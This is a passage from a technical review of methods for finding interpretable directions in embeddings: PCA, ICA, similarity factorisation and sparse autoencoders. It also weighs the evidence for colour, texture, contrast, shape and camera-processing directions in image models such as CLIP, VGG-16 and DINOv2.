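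These methods are also limited to finding what someone thought to label. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier attempts to build whole embeddings out of predefined axes, including some that use pairs of opposites to name both ends of an axis. Such embeddings are easy to read, but they leave out anything the predefined axes don't cover. The other four methods find directions without labels, and people or language models try to name them afterwards.

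### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs only the embeddings. After subtracting the average embedding from each one, it finds the direction along which the projections vary most. It does this by maximising *a*ᵀ*Ca* over all vectors *a* of length 1, where *C* is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Each later axis is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Embeddings with 300 numbers each give up to 300 axes, ordered from most variance to least.

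For the mugs and buses, the first axis is (0.75, 0.66), and it accounts for 95 percent of the variance. It mostly measures size. The buses have projections of 8.6 and 7.1 on it, and the mugs have projections of 2.9 and 1.4. Colour is on the second axis, which accounts for the remaining 5 percent. PCA has roughly separated the two properties without any labels, but a researcher who kept only the first axis would have lost the colour information.

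High variance is not a sign of meaning, either. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) point out that the few highest-variance axes in word embeddings mostly encode how common a word is, and they found little to characterise the axes after those.

Results for satellite images are similar. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied AlphaEarth, a Google model that represents each ten-metre patch of land by 64 numbers. They used existing maps to define 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland, and counted how many groups each axis could detect. An axis counted as detecting a group if patches from one of the group's classes scored higher than other patches in at least 65 percent of comparisons, or lower in at least 65 percent. The median stored coordinate detected 12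 of the 20 groups. The median PCA axis detected 9, so PCA separated the concepts somewhat better but still left them heavily mixed.

A more basic problem is that PCA cannot single out the axes for redness and roundness if the two vary equally and independently. Every pair of perpendicular axes in their plane then captures the same variance, so the pair PCA returns depends on random variation in the sample.

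### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) resolves this by using more than variances and correlations. It begins with whitening, which rescales the PCA axes so that each has a variance of 1. Put the whitened embeddings of *n* items in the rows of a matrix *Z*. Because all variances are 1 and all correlations are 0, *Z*ᵀ*Z*/*n* is the identity matrix *I*. For any rotation *R*,

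(*ZR*)ᵀ(*ZR*)/*n* = *R*ᵀ(*Z*ᵀ*Z*/*n*)*R* = *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*.

The rotated data are still white, so variances and correlations can't be used to choose between rotations. ICA chooses the rotation that makes the values along each axis as unlike a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) as possible. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent quantities tend to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so if the current axes are mixtures of independent properties, unmixing them should make the distributions less bell-shaped.

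One measure of this is excess kurtosis. To compute it, we standardise the projections to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, average their fourth powers and subtract 3. A bell curve gives 0, while an axis on which most items score about the same and a few score very high gives a large positive number. Suppose that redness and roundness are each present in 10 percent of objects, independently. Each then has an excess kurtosis of 5.1. If we rotate the two standardised axes by 45 degrees, the new axes are still uncorrelated and still have a variance of 1, so PCA cannot distinguish them from the original ones. But their excess kurtosis is only 2.6. Excess kurtosis is highest when the axes line up with the two properties.

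The standard algorithm, FastICA, uses a related measure based on the function log cosh. It starts from a random rotation and adjusts it step by step. It returns at most one axis per stored coordinate. The axes are in no particular order, and the positive and negative ends of each are interchangeable.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) sets out the conditions under which ICA recovers the true properties. The properties must be statistically independent and combine linearly without loss of information, and at most one may follow a bell curve. The last condition rules out the case in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Independence is the least plausible condition for real embeddings, because properties such as redness and ripeness tend to occur together.

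The training objective for word vectors doesn't determine the axes or the angles between words, so the vectors can be rotated, stretched or skewed and still meet it equally well. ICA has the advantage that, in principle, it finds the same axes in all these versions. Whitening removes any stretching or skewing, and the search for non-Gaussian axes then determines the remaining rotation.

### Do the same ICA axes appear in different embeddings?

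Yamagiwa and colleagues first applied ICA to English word vectors of 300 numbers and labelled each axis with its highest-scoring word. For example, "ferrari" scores high on the "cars" and "italian" axes, and "kurosawa" on the "film" and "japanese" axes. The ICA axes also did better than PCA axes in a word intrusion test, which a later section explains.

They then looked for the same axes in separately trained embeddings. They took fastText vectors (fastText is a relative of word2vec) for 50,000 words in each of seven languages (English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese) and ran ICA on each language by itself. They used dictionaries only afterwards, to compare the results. For English and Spanish, they used 11,965 translation pairs to compute the correlation between every English axis and every Spanish axis, then matched the axes one by one, starting with the highest correlation.

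Among the 100 best-matched pairs of axes, the English and Spanish partners correlated clearly, while most other combinations had correlations close to zero. The best matches concerned first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. Picking the best pairs out of 90,000 correlations always produces some agreement, but PCA axes paired in the same way matched much more weakly.

Matching also worked between fastText and BERT, whose vectors depend on context, with shared axes for first names, ships and the sea, verbs, and numbers. The image experiments used 100,000 ImageNet photographs and five models. The image models' axes matched one another, and they also matched fastText's when the photographs' category names were used to link images to words. A match with words is less surprising for the reference image model, which had been trained to align with text, but ResMLP and Swin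 also matched fastText well without that training.

A translation test better measures how much the languages share. If the axes correspond across languages, an English word's scores should be closest to those of its translation. With ICA, this was true for 19 percent of words, averaged over five languages, compared with less than 1 percent with PCA. A rotation fitted to known translations reached 85 percent. The team then randomly rotated and rescaled every embedding. ICA's accuracy stayed at 19 percent, and the fitted rotation's accuracy fell to 19 percent.

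This confirms that ICA's axes do not depend on the stored coordinates. Yamagiwa and colleagues seem to overstate the result when they describe the axes as nearly universal. An accuracy of 19 percent is remarkable for a method that uses no translations, but it leaves most words unmatched.

Later checks also found less agreement. FastICA starts from a random rotation, so two runs on the same data can give different axes. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, ran FastICA ten times on the fastText vectors for English, Japanese and Chinese and grouped the resulting axes into 300 clusters per language. They rated each cluster by how similar its members were to one another, minus how similar they were to all other axes. A rating above 0.8 meant an axis reappeared reliably, and 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and only 64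 in Japanese scored that high.

They then used a statistical test instead of best-match pairing and found 47 groups of corresponding axes across the languages, 26 of which included all three. Themes included fishing, religion, film, mathematics and the army. Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar enough, and their agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36, where 1 is perfect). Some axes do seem to be shared, but they are a minority of the 300.

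Some directions are much more stable than others. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) fitted ICA to sentence embeddings from eight starting points and found that the main direction was highly stable across them.

ICA can also fail to reach a stable solution. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran FastICA on a million internal vectors from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. With the usual stopping rule, which requires every axis to stabilise, FastICA succeeded on only 2 layers. It succeeded on 10 when all the vectors were scaled to the same length and only 95 percent of the axes had to stabilise.

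Liu and Han then sampled 150 stable axes from three language models and tried to label them, checking each label against new sentences as well as top examples. Replacing "after" with "when" in one sentence changed its score on the axis labelled "after" from −22.4 to −1.0. Of the 150 axes, 127 got a high-confidence label. They also found that the least Gaussian axes tended to need the least context, so ICA's criterion may favour directions that respond to particular words or short phrases. Such directions are also the easiest to label.

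### Non-negative factorisation of similarities

Another way to avoid the arbitrary axes is to discard them at the start and keep only the similarities between items. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, developed a general version of this approach, known as SRF. Its input is a table *S* with one similarity for each pair of items. For embeddings that contain negative numbers, such as CLIP's, they use

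*S*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2*σ*²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. SRF then looks for a matrix *W* with one row per item and one column per derived dimension. It minimises

‖*S* − *WW*ᵀ‖², with every entry of *W* at least 0.

The similarity of two items is approximately the dot product of their rows in *W*, so two items are similar if they score high on the same dimensions.

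Rotating the original embeddings changes no distances, so *S* and therefore *W* stay the same. But for any rotation *Q*, (*WQ*)(*WQ*)ᵀ = *WQQ*ᵀ*W*ᵀ = *WW*ᵀ, so *WQ* fits the similarities as well as *W* does. The requirement that *W* have no negative entries has to rule out these alternatives.

Suppose a brick and a tennis ball have a similarity of 0, and a tomato has a similarity of 0.7 to each. The rows (1, 0) for the brick, (0, 1) for the ball and (0.7, 0.7) for the tomato reproduce these similarities. If entries can't be negative, as in the models of Wang and colleagues, these rows can't be rotated by even a few degrees, because an entry would become negative. Pairs of very dissimilar items therefore fix the directions of the axes.

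The choice of *σ* affects how many such pairs there are. Mahner and colleagues set it to 0.4 times the median distance between items. Two items at the median distance then have a similarity of 0.04, so at least half of all pairs have a similarity close to 0. This helps to determine the axes, but it also makes *S* nearly the same for items that are far apart and items that are very far apart. The resulting dimensions are more like graded membership of a group, such as animals, than like scales with two opposite ends.

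To choose the number of dimensions, SRF hides some of the similarities, fits *W* to the rest and checks how well it predicts the hidden ones. But the similarities are not independent. If 40 dimensions described 1,854 images exactly, about 73,000 suitably chosen similarities could determine all 1.7 million. A model with too many dimensions could then predict the hidden similarities with no loss of accuracy, so SRF limits how many similarities the fit can use. The number of dimensions matters for labelling because surplus dimensions can fit noise and still look coherent to a person.

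For one version of CLIP and 1,854 photographs of objects, this procedure selected 40 dimensions, which explained 88 percent of the variance in similarity. Some were perceptual, such as colour, and others were semantic, such as animacy (whether something is alive). The team repeated the fit from 30 random starting points, matched the dimensions using half of the images and compared them on the other half. The average reliability was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every run gave the same dimensions. Mahner and colleagues used the same kind of factorisation in their comparison of 162 models. They also found good stability when they refitted a single model, with a median of 0.84 on a different measure.

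So the colour and animacy dimensions do not depend on a particular starting point. But their labels could still be wrong, because they are based mainly on the highest-scoring images. In simulations where the true dimensions were known, SRF recovered them well when each item had only a few, and less well when the dimensions were diffuse and overlapped. Finding the matching directions in CLIP's own space requires a further regression, as it did for the VGG-16 dimensions.

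### Sparse autoencoders

According to the superposition hypothesis, embeddings store more properties than they have coordinates. PCA and ICA would then miss some of these properties, because they give at most one axis per coordinate. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use dictionaries that can hold many more directions than there are coordinates.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the output of E5, a model that represents each sentence by 1,024 numbers. Their dictionary has 12,288 entries, 12 times as many. Let *D* be a matrix whose 12,288 columns are the dictionary directions, and let *b* be a learned vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder turns an embedding *x* into a list *z* of 12,288 activations, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*:

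*z* = TopK(ReLU(*D*ᵀ(*x* − *b*)), 32)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*.

In words, the encoder subtracts *b*, takes the dot product with every dictionary direction, replaces negative results with zero and keeps only the 32 largest. The decoder multiplies each of the 32 corresponding directions by its activation and adds up the results. Many other SAEs learn separate weights for the encoder instead of reusing *D*.

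Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² plus a smaller auxiliary term. Some entries may stop activating for all sentences, and the auxiliary term trains these "dead" entries to predict the remaining error, *x* − *x̂*.

In the pentagon example, the dictionary contains the directions of five features in two coordinates. An input with only feature A is stored as (1, 0), and its dot products with A to E are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. If the encoder keeps only the largest activation, it correctly identifies A, which could not be identified from the second coordinate alone. If the input contains both A and B and the encoder keeps two activations, it picks the right pair but gives each an activation of 1.31 instead of 1, because the two directions overlap. The reconstruction is therefore 31 percent too long. Overlap is usually much smaller in a space of 1,024 dimensions.

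Shin and Kim trained their SAE on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. With 32 active entries, it explained 92.6 percent of the variance in the embeddings, and only 0.74 percent of its entries were dead. A dictionary a third of the size explained 91.4 percent, so the extra 8,192 entries improved the reconstruction only slightly. A later section covers what SAEs leave unexplained and how much they vary between training runs.

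Shin and Kim report an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.041 between dictionary directions as evidence that the entries represent distinct concepts. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average about 0.025, so the low similarity is little evidence that the directions are meaningful.

GPT-4o-mini, a language model, labeled each entry from the sentences that activated it most strongly, with instructions to refuse if there was no clear pattern. The labels are often very specific, such as reviews by music critics, places that a storm hit hardest, or the number 21. One entry responds to "Ajax", whether the sentence is about the football club, the warship or the Greek hero. It could count as polysemantic or as a good detector of a name. The median entry activates on only about 1 in 100,000 sentences, or roughly 40 in the whole collection, which leaves few examples for testing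 its label.

Benson and colleagues carried out a more demanding test on the AlphaEarth embeddings. They trained an SAE with 1,024 entries, of which 16 were active on average, and compared it with one whose dictionary consisted of fixed random directions, so that only its encoder was trained. The median stored coordinate detected 12 of the 20 concept groups. In the trained SAE, 88 percent of the working entries detected at most one group, compared with 89 percent in the SAE with the random dictionary.

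Sparsity alone explains this result. An entry that is zero on almost every patch of land cannot detect many broad concepts, whatever its direction, and 80 percent of the trained entries detected none. Training did improve reconstruction. The trained SAE left 2.7 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 22 percent for the random dictionary and 30 percent for the first 16 PCA axes. The learned directions therefore describe the embeddings much better, but this is not evidence that each one has its own meaning.

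Benson and colleagues also found that the leading SAE entries were roughly pieces of the leading PCA axes, each covering one region of the world. An SAE may therefore split a broad property across many narrow entries, and someone who inspects them one at a time could miss the property.

Jiang and colleagues use SAEs to build a new, readable embedding of a document. They run the document through a language model, apply an SAE to the model's internal vector for each word or word fragment, and record the highest activation of each SAE entry across the document. The resulting embedding has up to 65,536 entries and is useful for searching and comparing texts, but it does not explain the directions in an existing sentence embedding such as E5's.

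SAEs also take a lot of computing power to train. Liu and Han note that one public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models took more than 20 percent of the amount used to train GPT-3. They found ICA competitive with public SAEs at concentrating information about a concept in a few directions, although earlier work had found no advantage for ICA. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, leaves open whether ICA is just a simple baseline or a method that researchers have underrated.

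### How the methods compare

| Method | Supervision needed | What fixes the axes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors and probes | Labelled or paired examples of each property | The labels | The direction tracks another property that accompanies the labelled one |
| PCA | None | Variance, with all axes perpendicular | The largest variation is not the most meaningful, and axes with similar variance are arbitrary |
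| ICA | None | Independent properties that do not follow bell curves | The algorithm does not settle, or many axes change between runs |
| Non-negative factorisation | None, but someone must choose a similarity measure | Non-negative scores, together with pairs of very dissimilar items | Overlapping dimensions blur, and surplus ones fit noise |
| Sparse autoencoders | None, but someone must choose the dictionary size and the number of active entries | Sparse activations | Entries look selective because they are rarely active, and broad properties split into pieces |

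## Which visual properties have directions in image embeddings?

Image embeddings contain information about colour, texture, contrast and shape, but the evidence that each has its own direction is much stronger for some than for others. Mahner and colleagues' study of VGG-16 is the broadest, because its 70 derived dimensions cover several of these properties. Its design comes from an experiment on people.

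### What people and VGG-16 base similarity on

People can compare objects by animacy, shape, colour, function and much else. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) investigated which of these criteria matter most by asking people to pick the odd one out from three photographs. A model with 49 interpretable dimensions, fitted to 1.46 million answers about 1,854 everyday objects, predicted new answers well. The objects were all concrete, so the dimensions don't cover abstract concepts (Riesenhuber, 2020, *How the mind sees the world*).

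Mahner and colleagues simulated the same task with VGG-16. For comparison, they also fitted a new set of human dimensions to a larger collection of answers:

| | People | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out choices | 4.7 million | 20 million |
| Photographs | 1,854 | 24,102 |
| Derived dimensions | 68 | 70 |
| Variance in similarity explained | 83% | 84% |
| Dimensions whose nature raters found unclear | 7% | 9% |
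| Variance explained by dimensions rated uninterpretable | 4% | 8% |

Twelve people labelled the VGG-16 dimensions. For each dimension, they saw 30 photographs in five rows. The top row held the highest scorers, and the other rows held photographs from around the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles, counting from the top. This is better than showing only the highest scorers, because the labellers could see whether a property faded as the scores fell, but they saw nothing from the lower two-thirds of the ranking. Besides "round", "green" and "food-related", their labels included "white", "transparent", "stringy" and "fire-related".

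Two experts then rated each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed 82 percent of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while many more of the VGG-16 dimensions were visual or mixed. The same was true of four other networks, including CLIP, though CLIP's dimensions were less visual than VGG-16's. Within VGG-16, the visual share was largest in the early layers.

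The experts all worked in the same laboratory, so their idea of "semantic" might have been unusual. To check this, the team tried to predict each dimension from word vectors trained only on text. These predictions reliably separated the dimensions rated semantic from those rated visual. People might also have given semantic answers because the instructions told them to focus on the object, so the team repeated 300 of the comparisons with instructions to consider the whole image. The answers did not detectably change.

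Networks other than these five also have visual dimensions. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with varied designs and found that those shared across networks encode both low-level image statistics and semantic properties.

### How well the VGG-16 labels hold up

Mahner and colleagues tested their labels in three ways, using the regressions that predict each derived dimension from VGG-16's stored coordinates. They made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced a score, and these regions generally fitted the label. They also used an image generator to produce pictures with the highest possible score on a dimension. These matched the labels too, but like other top-items tests, this one examines only the extreme end of the scale.

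In the third and strongest test, the team edited the colour, shape or background of photographs, and the scores mostly changed as expected from the labels. But the paper's supplement shows only three examples, in which the team turned a white toilet black, made a set of bottles more curved and replaced the background behind a manhole. Three photographs chosen as illustrations aren't enough to estimate how often such predictions would fail.

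The comparison with people was less favourable. The similarities between objects in the two sets of dimensions had a correlation of 0.55. When the team paired each human dimension with its closest VGG-16 counterpart, a few pairs had correlations of up to 0.80, and the rest were lower. Through this comparison, the team found that VGG-16's "animal" dimension gives high scores to cages and mesh, and that its "string" dimension includes objects that are not string-like, perhaps because they are thin and curved.

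None of the three tests of the labels had revealed these mismatches. A dimension labelled as a colour, texture or shape can therefore pass several plausible tests and still track something broader than its label.

The team also removed dimensions one at a time and measured how the predicted odd-one-out choices changed. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people's choices, while visual or mixed ones mattered most for VGG-16's. People and VGG-16 agreed on many choices even though different dimensions influenced them. Removing a dimension changes only the fitted description, not VGG-16 itself, so these results are not evidence that the network uses roundness or greenness to classify photographs.

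### Colour

Colour needs more than one direction. Hues form a circle, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, and no straight line can put a circle in order. Two directions are enough in a simplified model with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue:

| Hue | Projection on red–green | Projection on yellow–blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Yellow | 0 | 1 |
| Green | −1 | 0 |
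| Blue | 0 | −1 |

The red–green direction can't distinguish yellow from blue, since both have a projection of 0. Lightness and saturation (how vivid a colour is) need further directions. So it is usually better to ask whether a model has a direction for a particular colour or contrast than whether it has one for colour in general.

The method used to find the directions affects what each one describes. Non-negative dimensions tend to describe single colours, like the "green" and "white" dimensions of VGG-16, while an ICA axis can describe a pair of opposites.

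In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues found such opposites in the first two layers of the classifier InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. They took the activations at one random position in each of a million photographs and fitted 16 ICA axes per layer. To interpret each axis, they generated pictures whose activations matched points along it. Four kinds of axis showed colour contrasts: green against purple, orange against blue, green against red, and blue against red. Others corresponded to the spacing, angle or light-dark order of edges.

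The researchers had hoped to find these axes, based on an earlier hand-made catalogue of the neurons in those layers. They judged the pictures by eye and warned of confirmation bias. But they also tested the method on a bank of artificial edge filters with three known properties. ICA recovered all three, PCA missed one, and non-negative factorisation found none.

A colour-contrast detector in an early layer compares neighbouring areas, so it responds strongly to green next to purple, for example, but much less to a plain green wall. It also responds to only one small patch, whereas an embedding from the end of the network represents the whole picture. The number of colour-detecting units in AlexNet fell sharply from the first convolutional layer to the last, so early colour signals may not survive unchanged.

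Evidence from several models and methods, including some interventions, shows that image embeddings retain some colour information. Non-negative factorisation produced colour dimensions for both CLIP and VGG-16, and *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* swapped colours in SigLIP2's reconstructions by transforming the embeddings. The next step would be to compare images' scores on colour directions with their measured colour across a whole collection. This is easier for colour than for most properties because a computer can measure it directly from the pixels.

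### Texture

Texture is harder to define. Labels such as "stringy", "repetitive" and "fine-grained" describe different properties, and a single surface can have all three. People use such properties to compare materials. *Core dimensions of human material perception* collected 1.8 million similarity judgements on 600 photographs of materials and derived 36 dimensions, including "repetitive" and "green". These dimensions come from human judgements, which a network need not share.

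In *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026) used human judgements to learn directions in the features of CORnet-S, an image classifier whose four main blocks correspond to areas of the primate visual system. In each trial, people saw a reference picture and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the reference.

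The model works in four steps:

1. It runs a picture *x* through CORnet-S and averages each channel over the picture, giving a list *B*(*x*) of 960 numbers from all four blocks.
2. It computes *μ*(*x*) = *WB*(*x*) + *b*, where *W* has one row per perceptual dimension. Each row is a direction in the feature space, apart from its length.
3. It adds random noise to *μ*(*x*), because people don't always give the same answer to the same question.
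4. It chooses the distorted picture whose noisy point is closer to that of the reference.

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, the noise and the distance measure to make the human choices as probable as possible. CORnet-S itself does not change.

With two dimensions, the model agreed with individual human answers on the BAPPS dataset 67.0 percent of the time. Adding more dimensions raised this only to 68.8 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and because people disagree with each other, no model could score above about 80 percent.

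To interpret the two dimensions, Zhao and colleagues arranged pictures in a grid by their scores on each. One dimension appeared to correspond to texture and the other to colour. On a second dataset, PieAPP, one dimension ran from large repeated structures to fine clutter, and the other from warm, colourful scenes to muted ones. On NIGHTS, which compares different generated pictures of the same subject, one dimension corresponded to colour, but the other ran from single subjects to repeated elements such as fences, which is at best loosely related to texture.

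Besides the judging by eye, the choice of dataset is a reason for caution. The distortions in BAPPS include blur, noise, compression and changes of colour, so a model that predicts which distortion looks worse will learn about colour and fine detail. These two axes might not be as prominent in other judgements.

The other reason is that the axes may be partly arbitrary. The model measures distance as

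*d* = (Σ *α*ₘ|*z*ₘ − *r*ₘ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*),

where *z* and *r* are the noisy points for a distorted picture and the reference, *α*ₘ is the weight of dimension *m*, and training chooses *p*. If *p* is 2 and the weights are equal, this is ordinary distance, and rotating both axes together with the noise changes no prediction. The model could then fit equally well with two mixtures of texture and colour as its axes. Values of *p* other than 2 favour particular axes. The fact that colour recurs across three datasets also suggests that the result is not just an accident of rotation.

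The model achieved nearly all of its performance with 3 dimensions on BAPPS, 9 on PieAPP and 96 on NIGHTS. Zhao and colleagues labelled the CORnet-S channels with a version of Network Dissection, then examined the 20 channels with the largest weights in each dimension. When there were more dimensions, each one drew on a more varied mix of concepts and was harder to describe in words. Colours and textures still dominated the dimensions for BAPPS and PieAPP, while those for NIGHTS relied more on object parts and whole objects.

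So there are directions that track something like texture, but their exact meaning is less certain than that of a "green" dimension.

### Contrast and brightness

"Contrast" can refer to colour or to luminance. The colour-contrast detectors in InceptionV1 compare hues, whereas luminance contrast is the difference between light and dark areas, whatever their colour. A black-and-white photograph has no colour contrast but can have high luminance contrast.

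Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics …*, measured how luminance contrast affects the outputs of 45 models, including versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They compared pairs of simple images, such as faint stripes and a plain grey field. Their measure of difference was the angle between the two outputs,

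*S* = arccos(cosine similarity) / π,

which is 0 when the outputs point the same way. They then checked whether *S* varied with the pattern in the way that human perception does.

No model matched people's ability to detect very faint patterns on a plain background, and responses to coloured patterns tended to be less regular than responses to grey ones. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP were much closer to people on masking, where a strong background pattern hides a weaker one. They also roughly reproduced contrast constancy, people's tendency to see clearly visible stripes of equal contrast as equally strong whatever their width, but they did not do so for very wide stripes.

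These experiments measure distances, so they are only indirect evidence about directions. Wide and narrow stripes could move an embedding the same distance from grey but in different directions. Contrast would then affect the embedding in an orderly way without having a single direction.

A linear probe could settle this, but the test images must be designed carefully because raising a photograph's contrast also strengthens its fine detail. A probe for contrast might therefore detect texture, and a probe for texture might detect contrast. *TMT* (2026), which adapts CLIP to infrared images, separates the two by probing CLIP's embeddings with two sets of altered pictures. One set varies the fine detail but keeps the average brightness fixed. The other varies overall brightness and contrast but keeps the edges and the structure of the texture the same.

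*Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) measured how far common image edits move CLIP's embeddings. Changing brightness and contrast moved them very little, while blur and colour jitter (random changes to a picture's colours) moved them more. Colour jitter usually changes brightness and contrast as well, so its larger effect may come from changes in hue and saturation, or from stronger settings.

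An embedding can encode a property reliably even if changing that property moves the embedding only slightly. Suppose brightening a photograph always moves its embedding by 0.05 in the same direction, and different photographs vary by only about 0.01 along that direction. The shift would be tiny compared with the distance between the embeddings of a cat and a car, but projecting onto that direction would identify the brightened photographs almost perfectly. Small shifts are therefore good evidence that brightness has little effect on overall similarity, but a probe may still detect it.

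Contrast clearly affects these embeddings, but the case for one general contrast direction is weaker than the case for directions that track particular colours.

### Shape

People labelled some of the dimensions derived from VGG-16 as round, box-like and tube-shaped. This is somewhat surprising because Cai and colleagues note that earlier work found that standard classifiers trained on ImageNet rely strongly on texture rather than shape. The findings are compatible because an embedding can contain information about shape even if the classifier gives it little weight when naming objects.

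Shape labels are hard to verify because shape and category are correlated. Plates, coins and balls are round, while books and refrigerators are box-like. A dimension that detected tableware and sports equipment might look like a roundness dimension if judged by its highest-scoring pictures. The edited bottles address this problem because they remained bottles as their outline changed, but they are only one example. A convincing test would apply the same change of outline to many kinds of objects, and would also vary colour and texture while keeping the outline fixed.

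A single direction can't capture some shape properties, such as the angle of an edge. Angle is circular, like hue, because a plain line looks the same after a turn of 180 degrees. Representing all angles therefore takes at least two directions, although one may work over a limited range. According to Dey and colleagues, earlier researchers found by hand that the orientation of curves explained the responses of whole groups of neurons in InceptionV1. This is good evidence that the network represents curves, but not that one direction measures "curviness".

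For shape as a whole, then, the labels are plausible but the tests are thin.

### Compression and camera settings

The best evidence from linear readouts concerns properties most people would never notice, such as how a photograph was processed or which camera took it. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 image models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, by training linear classifiers to predict these properties from the embedding alone.

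Such a classifier extends the linear probe to several possible answers. It has a separate *w* and *b* for each and chooses the answer with the highest *w*·*x* + *b*. It prefers answer *i* to answer *j* when

(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)·*x* + *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ > 0,

so *w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ gives a direction that separates the two. With six types of JPEG compression there are 15 such pairs. High accuracy is evidence that directions separate the types, but not that they all lie along one "compression" axis.

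| Property | Possible answers | Accuracy from guessing | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6 | 17% | Caption-trained models can exceed 80% |
| Sharpening | 3 | 33% | Caption-trained models can exceed 80% |
| Resizing | 3 | 33% | Caption-trained models can exceed 80% |
| Interpolation method used in resizing | 4 | 25% | Best models well above guessing |
| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11% | Over 20% in every caption-trained model, over 30% in some |

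The first four results, for ImageNet photographs, are particularly convincing because the researchers processed the photographs themselves. They assigned a setting at random to each training photograph and tested every setting on the same held-out photographs, so the content of the pictures can't explain the accuracy. This is the input version of the intervention test on a large scale.

Ramos and colleagues couldn't assign cameras at random in the same way. Bird photographers, for instance, often use long lenses, so a classifier could guess the lens from the bird. They reduced this problem by covering the central 95 percent of each photograph and using different photographers for training and testing. The models still predicted exposure time, aperture, light sensitivity (ISO), focal length and the camera itself better than chance. Exposure time isn't the same as brightness, because cameras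 often use a longer exposure to compensate for a dark scene.

These traces also affect similarity. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each photo to search for its match from the other type of camera. The search succeeded less often when all the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query. One model's success rate fell from near-perfect to below 85 percent. Models trained on captions showed the largest differences, so two pictures can be close in CLIP's space partly because similar cameras took them.

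### How training decides what survives

Image embeddings contain information about JPEG compression even though captions almost never mention it, probably because training does not remove that information.

Self-supervised models such as DINOv2 learn to match crops of the same picture after random changes to each crop, called augmentations, which include colour jitter, blurring and conversion to grey. If the embeddings depend heavily on exact colours, those of two crops from the same picture will no longer match, and this increases the training loss.

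The size of the penalty depends on how strong the changes are. Suppose a colour score varies between pictures with variance *U*, and jitter adds an independent random amount with variance *J* to each crop. The correlation between the scores of two crops from the same picture is then

*U* / (*U* + *J*).

With *U* = 1 and weak jitter of *J* = 0.1, the correlation is 0.91. Colour is still useful for identifying which crops belong together, so the network benefits from keeping colour information. With *J* = 4, the correlation falls to 0.2, and colour is mostly unhelpful for this. The same reasoning applies to contrast, sharpness and any other property that augmentations change.

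Training on captions instead rewards a network for representing what captions mention. The network has to represent redness to match a photograph with "a red car", but it gains little from representing contrast if captions rarely mention it. This fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that CLIP's dimensions are less visual than VGG-16's. But CLIP is usually trained without heavy augmentation, so nothing pushes it to discard contrast or compression, and information about both may remain as a by-product of other features.

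A model trained with colour augmentation can still be sensitive to colour. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compared CLIP and DINO on pairs of images that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. CLIP tended to group images by the type of object or by text in the picture, while DINO was more sensitive to colour schemes and less affected by changes of orientation. Based on the formula, colour sensitivity may survive training with colour jitter if the jitter is mild compared with the differences between pictures, because the general colour scheme remains a useful clue even when exact shades do not. The paper's evidence is a set of representative examples, so the average size of the difference between the models is unknown.

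Ramos and colleagues tested the effect of augmentation by training a CLIP-style model on captioned images with and without the colour jitter, greyscale conversion and blurring that DINOv2 uses. They did this both from scratch and by continuing the training of an existing model. The augmentations greatly reduced the accuracy of linear readouts for compression, sharpening and resizing. They also made the model's object recognition less dependent on how the images had been processed. The effect for camera settings was smaller and less consistent.

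Since the captions and the network design stayed the same, this is good causal evidence that augmentation weakens these directions. The augmentations didn't include JPEG compression, so the effect can extend to properties that training never deliberately varied, probably because blurring destroys the fine detail that carries compression traces. But augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP also learns from captions without heavy augmentation, yet it encodes less information about JPEG compression than other models of its kind. Ramos and colleagues could not identify the reason, partly because developers often keep their training data and methods private.

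## Which properties have directions in text embeddings?

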